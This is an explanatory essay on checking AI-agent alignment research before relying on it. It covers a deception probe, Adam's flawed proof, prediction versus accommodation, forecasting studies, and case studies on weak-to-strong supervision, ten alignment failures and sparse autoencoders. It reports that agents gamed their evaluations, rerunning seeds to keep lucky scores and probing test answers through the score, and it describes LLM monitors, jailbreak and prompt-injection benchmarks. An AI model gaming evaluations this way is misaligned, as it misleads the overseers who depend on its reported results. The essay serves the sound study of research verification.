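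Reddi and colleagues built a simple example in which this matters. A single parameter can take any value from −1 to 1, and its slope repeats in a cycle of three, such as 3, −1, −1. The slopes in each cycle add up to 1, so the best value is −1. With all steps given as multiples of the learning rate, ordinary gradient descent moves 3 units toward −1 and then 2 units back, a net gain of 1 unit per cycle. Adam with β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, once its averages settle, moves about 1.05 units toward −1, then 0.76 and 0.97 units back. The large slope points toward the best value, but Adam's division shrinks that step to about the size of the other two, so the parameter drifts to 1, the worst value available.

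Such a low β₂ is unusual in practice, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a similar example exists for every fixed pair of settings with β₁ < √β₂. Common settings meet this condition. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) lists the settings for several language models. The developers of GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or a close variant with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which meets the condition because √0.95 is about 0.97.

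All this successful training was excellent evidence that Adam trains neural networks, but almost no evidence for the theorem. Engineers watch a network's error during training and change the settings if it stops falling, so they do not need the theorem to be true. Their success was about equally likely whether the theorem was true or false, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change our confidence in the theorem. People had seen Adam fail to converge in some applications, which was a warning, but Reddi and colleagues found the mistake by examining the proof.

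They proposed a modified optimizer, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest *v*ₜ so far so that the effective learning rate cannot grow. Their proof for AMSGrad also had a gap. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Tran and Le, 2019) found that the proof treated certain settings as equal when they were not, as Kingma and Ba's proof had, and gave a corrected proof. Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still seems to be more widely used than AMSGrad, even though Adam's guarantees are weaker.

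Mathematicians have since worked out much of how Adam behaves. In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that Reddi and colleagues fixed the settings and then constructed a problem to defeat them, whereas engineers start with a problem and then choose settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that when the problem comes first, Adam converges if β₂ is large enough for that problem and β₁ < √β₂, though on noisy problems it may only get close to a point where the slope is zero. If β₂ is too small, Adam can diverge. They also tried 2,500 combinations of settings on two image-recognition tasks and found that the error was small for almost any β₁ as long as β₂ was large.

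Heilman and Mohanty extended the negative result in July 2026. For every setting of β₁ and β₂, they constructed a problem on which Adam's average performance stays worse than the best fixed choice. They did the same for newer optimizers such as AdamW and Muon. Their result is compatible with the convergence proof because they again chose the problem after fixing the settings.

Neither result explains why Adam does so much better than ordinary gradient descent on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Zhang (2026), in *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, attributes the advantage to the error function of these networks, whose curvature is very different for different blocks of parameters. Zhang proves that Adam's separate scaling of each parameter suits this structure, but writes that Adam's practical behavior "remains poorly understood", twelve years after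 its introduction.

The false theorem did little damage to the people who used Adam, because they could see whether training was working. The developer in the example should not expect a false claim about the probe to be as harmless, because a project that relies on the probe to find lies has no falling error curve to watch and may not notice when the probe stops working.

### Three claims in one milestone

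When the agents report that they have built a deception probe, they are making three claims. The first is that the probe works on the current model and the kinds of answers they tested. The second is that it works elsewhere, for example on the next model. The third is that their explanation of how it works is right. For instance, they might explain that the probe detects a signal the model produces whenever it states something it believes to be false.

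| Claim | Probe | Adam | What use can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works here | It flags lies in the first project's data | It trains a particular network | Often a great deal, if a failure would be visible |
| It works elsewhere | It flags lies by the next model | It trains other kinds of network | Only the settings where people have tried it, and to some extent similar ones |
| The explanation is right | It detects a signal of believed falsehood | The 2014 proof | Usually little |

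The filter project, with its comparison model, is a good test of the first claim. Its success supports the second claim only as far as other settings resemble the project's, and some alignment methods have worked in one setting and failed in the next. A failure on the next model would not refute the first claim, so the developer should record each claim's status separately.

A tool can work reliably even if the explanation of why it works is wrong, so repeated success is weak evidence for the explanation. *The role of replication studies in theory building* (Irvine, 2021) illustrates this with the physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who compared thermometers in the 1840s. Regnault found that air thermometers agreed with one another better than mercury ones did. He recognized that this consistency did not prove that they measured temperature accurately, and the theory of the time could not establish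 what they were reliably doing. Similarly, the probe could give consistent results across a dozen projects because it reliably detects hesitant wording.

Irvine explains that agreement between methods is more convincing when they reach the same answer by different causal routes. Counting the differences between two methods is not enough, because a second team of agents could build another probe with new code and a different type of classifier, and that probe could easily make the same mistake if it learned from the same role-played lies. A more independent check would first establish what the model knows by asking it the same questions when it has no reason to lie, then look for answers that contradict this. Irvine adds that designing a truly independent check takes a fairly good theory of the thing being measured, which new fields often lack, and this difficulty applies to the probe too.

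The filter project did not need the right explanation of why the probe works, just as engineers used Adam without one. The developer needs it to decide whether to trust the probe on an untested model, because the explanation is the main reason to expect the probe to work there. Testing the explanation requires a case where the result would differ if a rival explanation were true, for example that the probe only detects instructions to lie. The model trained to lie about one subject is such a case, because nobody instructs it to lie.

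## Confirming a result by predictions made in advance

Before the other team finishes training the model that lies about one subject, the developer can write down a prediction of how the probe will perform on that model. How strongly a correct prediction supports the probe depends on what the developer chose to predict.

The best prediction to test is one that rival explanations do not imply. Predicting that the probe will catch role-played lies on a fresh set of questions would prove little, because a probe that only detects instructions to lie would catch them too. Testing the probe on the new model avoids this problem, because that model lies without instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes similar requirements proposed by philosophers. Karl Popper gave credit only for "risky" predictions, which people without the theory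 would expect to fail. Musgrave counted a prediction as novel only if the best rival theory did not imply it too.

Another explanation is that the probe reacts to the subject rather than to lying. If the new model lies about medicine, the probe might flag anything medical. To test this, the developer can also predict that the probe will flag few of the ordinary model's honest answers about medicine.

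The developer then adds the questions and the probe's threshold to the acceptance record, which already states what counts as a pass. The choice of criterion can greatly affect whether a result passes. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a study in *Nature*, repeated published studies and judged the outcomes by 13 criteria. The share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent, depending on the criterion.

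To show later that nobody has changed the prediction, the developer can record its content hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) froze three of the four test sets in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* this way before evaluating any model. When the lying model is ready, someone who did not build the probe should run the test and score the prediction.

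### Scoring a prediction

The *Brier score* measures how far a stated probability was from what happened:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecaster's probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who knows anything useful should average below that.

Suppose the developer writes down three predictions and asks two researchers how likely each is to come true. The first believes the probe works, and the second believes it only detects instructions to lie.

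| Prediction | Believer | Skeptic | Came true? | Believer's score | Skeptic's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe flags at least 90% of the new model's lies | 80% | 10% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| It flags at most 5% of the new model's honest answers | 90% | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| It flags at most 5% of the true answers the ordinary model gives when told to play a liar | 70% | 10% | No | 0.49 | 0.01 |
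| Average | | | | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The believer did better overall, and the skeptic did worse than someone who always answers 50 percent. They agreed on the prediction about honest answers, so it could not distinguish between them. The believer's one miss suggests that the probe reacts to instructions as well as to lies.

Forecasters do best under this rule by giving the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely expects a score of 0.21 for saying so and a worse 0.25 for claiming 90 percent. Three predictions are too few to rank two people, but scores over dozens of milestones would show which researchers or agents tend to overstate their results. The developer would use Bayes' rule to work out how confident to be in the probe itself, as with downstream use.

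### Prediction versus accommodation

Suppose instead that nobody wrote down a prediction, and the probe caught 70 percent of the lies. The agents might then blame the extra training for the shortfall and claim instead that the probe catches about 70 percent of lies in retrained models. This revised claim fits the result only because the agents made it fit. Philosophers call this *accommodation*, and have argued since the nineteenth century over whether it is weaker evidence than prediction.

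Patrick Maher's thought experiment is the best-known argument for giving more weight to predictions made in advance. One person watches 99 coin flips that look random, recites the outcomes, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 outcomes before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about the last flip. Maher argues that this is because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, while anyone can recite outcomes they have already seen.

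On the other side, John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions mainly impressed "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis whether it came before or after the data. Colin Howson gave the counterexample of someone who draws many tickets from an urn and estimates the share of black ones from the sample. The sample strongly supports the estimate, even though the estimate was built to fit it. Similarly, if the probe catches 460 of 500 randomly chosen lies that played no part in its development, the developer can reasonably conclude that it catches about 92 percent of lies of that kind.

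Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the flips alternate strictly between tails and heads. In this version, the person who watched the flips seems about as trustworthy as the one who predicted them, because anyone can see the pattern. Lange concluded that the difference in the original case did not come from the timing of the prediction itself.

Many philosophers now accept *weak predictivism*, a compromise on which a successful prediction is valuable as a sign of something else. It may show that nobody bent the hypothesis to fit, as defenders of the phlogiston theory did when they gave phlogiston negative weight to explain why some substances grow heavier as they burn. It may also show that nobody *overfitted* the hypothesis by fitting it to random noise in the data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that accommodation is defective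 only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

If weak predictivism is right, whether a prediction came before the result matters most to people who cannot inspect how a claim came about. A reviewer who had studied all two hundred of the agents' experiments could look for overfitting directly. The developer has put off that review, and so learns much more from a successful prediction than the reviewer would.

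Prediction also has a disadvantage. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) points out that scientists who have committed to a prediction have a motive to make the data agree with it, perhaps without realizing it. After the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, in 1903, more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, but N-rays do not exist. Scientists who fit a hypothesis to existing data have no such motive, because the hypothesis did not exist when they collected the data. Dellsén accepts that prediction often has advantages of its own. The developer can guard against bias toward a prediction by keeping the agents that made it away from the data and the scoring.

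### Freezing a method before its score

Chen and colleagues built a related safeguard into their August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers. Before an agent trains a model with a new method, it writes a "mini-paper" that describes the method, the reasons for trying it, the data and the training settings, but no results. The system freezes the text and later posts it with the score.

Two monitors, which are also language models, examine each method before it can receive a score. One checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The other compares the mini-paper with the code and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper omits a detail needed to repeat the run. An agent that edits its code after approval must get it approved again.

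These rules make it hard for an agent to see a high score and then invent a rationale for it, or to describe one method and run another. They do not stop an agent from rerunning the same model in the hope that noise will raise its score. A later search for cheating flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those were reruns of this kind. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard.

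Freezing also does not correct the bias that comes from reporting the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their comparison of agents with human researchers, where the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high on average. A held-out test removes this bias, and they also ran such tests.

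Mini-papers can't yet be graded as predictions. The published example says the training should carry over to unseen questions, but gives no expected score or probability. If agents had to include both, the accuracy of their predictions across hundreds of methods would show how well they understand their own work.

### How well outcomes can be forecast

A correct prediction is impressive only if an outsider would have found the outcome hard to guess. Forecasting studies measure how well outsiders can guess outcomes and test whether a forecast could replace the test itself.

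The *Nature* study belongs to SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. Its researchers tested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences against data that the original authors had not used. By the usual criterion of a statistically significant result with the same pattern, 55 percent of the claims and 49 percent of the papers replicated. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Giving every paper a 50 percent chance of replicating would therefore have been about right on average, but would not have identified which papers would replicate.

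People can do somewhat better. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes SCORE forecasts for 3,000 papers, of which the researchers could check 37 against replications. In one project, participants traded assets tied to each paper's replication, and the market price served as the forecast. In the other, groups discussed each paper and researchers combined the members' estimates. The markets were right 73 percent of the time and the groups 68 percent. With only 37 papers, the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, also found that markets have some predictive value, but concluded that running the replication is much more informative.

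Automated forecasts of replication started badly and have improved. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report that SCORE's automated systems could not tell claims that would replicate from claims that would not. In the first round of the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), a public competition, ten teams forecast 132 claims, and none beat the score of 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. For the second round, the organizers released the outcomes of the first-round claims as training data and gave teams 130 new claims. All 15 teams then beat 0.25, and median accuracy rose from 51 to 63 percent.

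The third round took its claims from a different replication project, on health behavior, and only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. Still, the Center for Open Science reports that 61 percent of the claims ranked in the top fifth by the forecasts replicated, compared with 29 percent in the bottom fifth. But the most confident forecasts were much too confident. The organizers suggest that the teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the earlier rounds, and warn that 41 claims are too few for firm conclusions.

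Language models can also predict the results of AI research experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had worked better. On language-processing ideas, their system was right 64.4 percent of the time and human experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

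In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict how much each of 269 proposed changes would raise or lower a score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time, but its forecasts explained only about half of the variation in outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large changes. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task; GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

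*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) drew on more than 2,600 experimental records and found that knowledge from past experiments raised the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes by 0.27. Zhao and colleagues showed 11 models the first fifth of 682 real training runs and asked them to forecast the rest. They scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 means perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On noisier reward curves, they scored 0.43 and 0.13. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the runs a developer would most want to know about.

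Forecasts are less accurate in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted 14 to 26 percent of experimental outcomes correctly and human experts about 20 percent. The experts could tell which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly, and their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable.

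These results support using forecasts to choose which milestones to test first, but not using them to replace the tests. A developer could also have a model forecast the same event when given no information about the probe. If the model gives the predicted outcome a 90 percent chance, the developer should look for a harder prediction.

### Where predictions fall short

"The filtered model will be more honest" is a weaker test than "it will tell between 20 and 30 percent fewer lies", because the direction of an effect is easier to guess than its size. A precise prediction still has to allow for chance. *TasteVal* (2026) had models forecast the scores of 1,173 AI experiments, and reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The scores varied enough between runs to limit how accurate any forecast could be.

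A team that makes many predictions can report only the ones that come true. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an older example, a study that compared many aspects of infant training, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. The team can address this problem by registering every prediction and publishing every score, even for predictions it has lost interest in.

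Some predictions also can't be tested soon enough to help. SCORE began in 2019 and reported its main results in 2026, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Nobody can test a prediction about how the probe will perform on a model two generations ahead within the six weeks the developer has allowed.

The hardest limit for alignment research is that success in one test setting may be weak evidence of success in another. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm to observe it. They have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with deliberately trained faults, and then judge how far the results apply to the real case. Results from different substitutes can also share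 errors, because they rely on the same assumptions and methods and often come from agents with the same training. The probe might perform as predicted on ten models that people trained to lie, and still miss the lies of a model that had learned to deceive without anyone intending it.

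## Alignment results that were tested by later use

Researchers have tested several alignment results outside the settings that produced them, and three cases are described in enough detail to compare. AI agents produced the first two results in 2026, and the people supervising the agents tested the results on new tasks and models before publishing. The third is a tool for reading a model's activations, which researchers developed for more than a year before its most informative tests.

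### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge. *Weak-to-strong supervision* is a way to study this problem with current models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples. A larger model then trains on those labels, including the wrong ones. A good training method gets the larger model to do better than the small one.

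The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would be right 80 percent of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75 percent using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

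In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to use a teacher model with half a billion parameters to train a student with four billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work at a cost of about $18,000.

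The agents could submit as many sets of predictions as they liked and see the score each time, which made the test much weaker. Some trained the same method with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Some changed their answer to a single test question and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the setup.

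The researchers had held out two other tasks, judging whether solutions to math problems and coding problems were correct. They applied two of the agents' leading methods to these tasks, and could retune the settings but not add or remove parts. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on coding. It relied heavily on the student's answers from before training, which were much less accurate for code.

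Next, the team tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise.

Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method was tried on a commercial model. The announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, which should mean the one that scored 0.97. The technical post by Wen and colleagues calls it one of the top-performing ideas and identifies it as an expectation-maximization method, with a listed score of 0.78. That method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, using the teacher's confidence and the untrained student's preferences. It then trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the trained student to improve the estimates, and repeats. If the technical post is right, the 0.97 method has had no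 published trial on a commercial model.

Wen and colleagues trace the disappointing result to the untrained model's preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for these preferences in the wrong way, because they made the model choose reply A or B immediately, without reasoning first. Anthropic adds that the team tried only one idea. A sound method could easily have failed such a trial, so the failure should lower confidence in the method only modestly.

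Both accounts also conclude that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with. The claim in an acceptance record for the best method should therefore name the chat task and the two small models. The later tests would then support extending the claim to math and, less firmly, to coding, but not to commercial models.

### Ten alignment failures

Wen and colleagues recommended that agents develop their methods on several datasets and that people test the results on entirely new ones. Two members of that team followed both recommendations in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, trained small open models to overcome ten failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page).

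For each failure, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The combined score is the geometric mean of these figures, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best methods' results ranged from closing 26 percent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

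The researchers had planned three further tests. The first was a held-out benchmark for each failure, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Some were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the benchmark switched to a new format in which the model used tools. For power seeking, it only added new games from a benchmark the agents had already worked on.

The second test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test for up to five turns, trying to elicit the bad behavior. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

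For the third test, the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. However, they had used those same benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models. The Petri audits are less biased evidence because Petri scores played no part in selecting the methods.

A separate experiment shows what these precautions prevented. One team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9 percent of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the team's winning method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9 percent). Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark (a test of whether disguised harmful requests get past a model's safety training) also made almost no progress on the others. A director who had set any one of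 these scores as the milestone would have seen a success but learned little about the underlying problem.

The audits also suggest that the highest benchmark scores overstate progress. For deception, Petri's rating of the worst behavior in a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.5 for the untrained model, 5.4 for a method near the middle of the agents' ranking, and 5.7 for the winner. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error, so the winner's higher benchmark score did not come with measurably better behavior in the audit. Results for prompt injection were similar, but the researchers audited only four methods for each of these two failures and treat the finding as an open question.

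A planned test can also be too weak. To check that safety training did not damage a model's other abilities, the researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. All ten winning methods passed, yet the instruction-following score fell with every one, and with five it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 test prompts, the check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the smaller drops might have been noise, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real decline that the check missed.

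To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year of experience in AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could learn from every method they tried. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities, which made the human ideas easy to beat. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

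The size of the agents' advantage depends on the comparison. For deception, Anthropic reports on its page about the study that the agents' best methods closed 85 percent of the gap on average, compared with 20 percent for the human proposals. It also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

Anthropic also describes a trial closer to real use, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, reached 72 percent.

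This result is more encouraging than that of the Sonnet 4 trial, but the 65 percent is again a score that the agent was trying to raise. Petri supplied that score here, whereas in the main experiments it was an independent test. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model normally goes through.

### Sparse autoencoders

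A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network meant to split a language model's activations into readable parts. A single neuron is often hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. An SAE represents the activations as a combination of *features* from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as baseball or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Training balances two goals. The features should reproduce the original activations *x* closely, and only a few should be active at once:

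loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and λ sets how heavily to penalize extra features. The formula doesn't require the features to be meaningful or useful. Researchers hoped they would be, and in 2023 two teams reported that SAEs found readable features in language models. Others soon scaled the method up to commercial models, designed better versions, and released large collections of trained SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies.

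Nobody knows which concepts a language model uses, so researchers could not check the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against a list of correct ones. Much of the early work instead measured how well SAEs reconstructed the model's activations. In 2025, three groups tested whether SAEs did practical tasks better than simpler tools.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on steering a model and on detecting concepts in text, and found that they were not competitive at either. Steering could mean, for example, making the model bring a chosen concept into its answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Asking for this in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. For detection, one of the best methods was to take the model's average activations for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it.

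In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes like the one in the example. For each of 113 classification tasks, they tried several kinds of probe and kept the one that did best on validation data. When they added probes built on SAE features to the options, they selected one for 14 of the tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. They had expected SAEs to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or badly labeled, but found no improvement on average there either. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team wrote that "we were initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", an advantage that disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong alternative.

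The third group was at Google DeepMind, which had itself invested heavily in SAEs. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests, including those that users disguise with jailbreaks. They trained probes on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of data and 0.999 on new kinds.

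A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, where the team had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAEs discarded relevant information. A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations scored up to 0.05 lower on the new data. Smith and colleagues also mention work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception, the same task as in the example.

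SAEs exposed a flaw in the training data. Every harmful request was a command rather than a question, so a probe could have succeeded by recognizing question marks. The team corrected the data before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe. The comparison may therefore understate what SAEs contribute, although Kantamneni and colleagues found such flaws with simpler methods as well.

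The DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. The team considered its own result too weak to justify the change alone, but several other groups had found similar problems. The researchers were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten a linear probe on their task. If a perfect SAE could also have failed, the failure was weaker evidence of a flaw in SAEs than they had assumed when they designed the test. By December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) was describing the team's move toward work that it could check on measurable tasks connected to safety.

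Later work has qualified the negative results without reversing them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because it relied on automatically written descriptions of what each feature does. They instead matched features to topics using labeled posts from online forums, and these features steered a model about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. Prompting still worked better. They also kept only the best matches between features and topics, so their results show that some features steer well, but don't show that a user could find such a feature for any concept.

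Other results are less favorable. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 percent of those features. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a finding that, in several settings, SAEs received similar interpretability scores on trained language models and on models with random parameters. Since a model with random parameters has learned nothing to interpret, a high score in those settings was little evidence that the features revealed how a model works. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an ordinary probe when the target is known, and SAEs for exploring a model without a fixed target.

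The original observation that many SAE features are readable has held up, but the broader expectation that readable features would make SAEs better than simple tools at practical work has not. Few early studies had stated that expectation as a claim with a target, so no particular result counted as missing a target.

### How the problems came to light

| Case | Detection delay | What others had built on it | How the test came about |
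|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong methods | None after publication, because the failed trials appeared with the result | Little or nothing | The researchers planned it |
| Methods for ten failures | None so far for the main methods, which passed their transfer tests | Little or nothing | The researchers planned it |
| Sparse autoencoders | About a year and a half from the first results to the main negative ones | A large literature, benchmarks and public collections of trained SAEs | Researchers who wanted to use SAEs compared them with simpler tools |

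Ordinary use did not expose the problem in any of these cases. SAEs come closest to an exception because the people who tested them wanted to use them, but those people would have noticed little from use alone. An SAE probe with 20 features classified familiar requests almost perfectly. It looked poor only when compared with a linear probe on jailbreaks that neither was trained on. Most earlier projects could succeed by improving the reconstruction of activations, whether or not SAEs were useful. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier reports of SAEs failing to help with a practical task.

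Planning explains only part of the difference in delay. A training method with a numerical target is easier to test than a general tool for understanding models, and the two agent studies are too recent for problems that emerge slowly to have appeared. Still, DeepMind's 2025 tests used mostly public datasets and a simple linear probe. Researchers could have run similar tests soon after the first SAEs, before so much other work had accumulated.

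### Planned transfer tests

A *planned transfer test* applies a result to models, data or tasks that played no part in producing it. The tester chooses these before seeing how the result performs on them. This tests the result without anyone having to review thousands of lines of code or wait for other projects to succeed or fail.

The deciding event in the probe's record is a test of this kind, using the model that lies about one subject, but it is up to six weeks away. The developer could run smaller tests in the first few days. It could retrain the probe on an older company model by the same recipe to see whether the method works on another model. If earlier safety tests recorded any lies that the current model told without being instructed to, it could also run the original probe on a few dozen of them. Following the SAE case, it could add a simple baseline, such as a language model that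 reads each answer and guesses whether it is a lie. If the baseline does as well as the probe, the three projects have little reason to depend on the probe.

The agents should not know which models and questions the tests will use, and the new settings must lack the patterns that a method could exploit in the old ones. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so its method could ignore the teacher. The researchers had prepared a second set of problems from another source to catch methods that did not generalize, but methods that exploited such patterns passed that test too, because the patterns also held in the new problems.

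## How an undetected error spreads through later research

Suppose the probe detects hesitant wording rather than lying, and the early transfer tests miss this because the model happened to hesitate whenever it lied in them. The three projects would then build this fault into their own results, and anyone who relied on those results would spread it further.

Take a conclusion that needs 20 earlier results to be right. If each has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 are right is

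0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a conclusion depends on 20 independent results all being correct, and each is 95 percent reliable, the conclusion is sound only about 36 percent of the time. Cutting the error rate of each result from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise that figure to about 82 percent.

The other calculation follows a single wrong result forward through research cycles, where a cycle is the time it takes to finish one round of projects and start the next. Suppose two projects build on the wrong result in the next cycle, two more build on each of those in the cycle after that, and so on. If someone finds the error after five cycles, it has reached

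2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62

later results. More than half of them date from the last cycle, so finding the error one cycle earlier would have spared 32. After ten cycles the total would be 2,046.

Real research branches less evenly. Most results attract little further work, a useful tool can attract dozens of projects at once, and growth stops when a program runs out of computing power or ideas. The calculation is still a reasonable estimate of how a result that many people want to use, such as the probe, spreads early on.

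### When faster research does more damage

Whether AI agents make the damage worse depends on how the error is discovered. Sometimes further research exposes it. For example, the fault in the probe might become obvious after five rounds of projects, each building on the last, because their results conflict. Those five rounds affect 62 results whether each round takes two months or two days, but the error is discovered sooner when the rounds are shorter.

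Other errors take time to surface however quickly the agents work. Training the company's next model might take ten weeks, and people might use the chatbot for months before discovering its lies. In the meantime, a faster research program produces more work that relies on the error.

| The error surfaces after | Two-week cycles | One-week cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Five cycles | 62 affected results, after ten weeks | 62 affected results, after five weeks |
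| Ten weeks | 62 affected results | 2,046 affected results |

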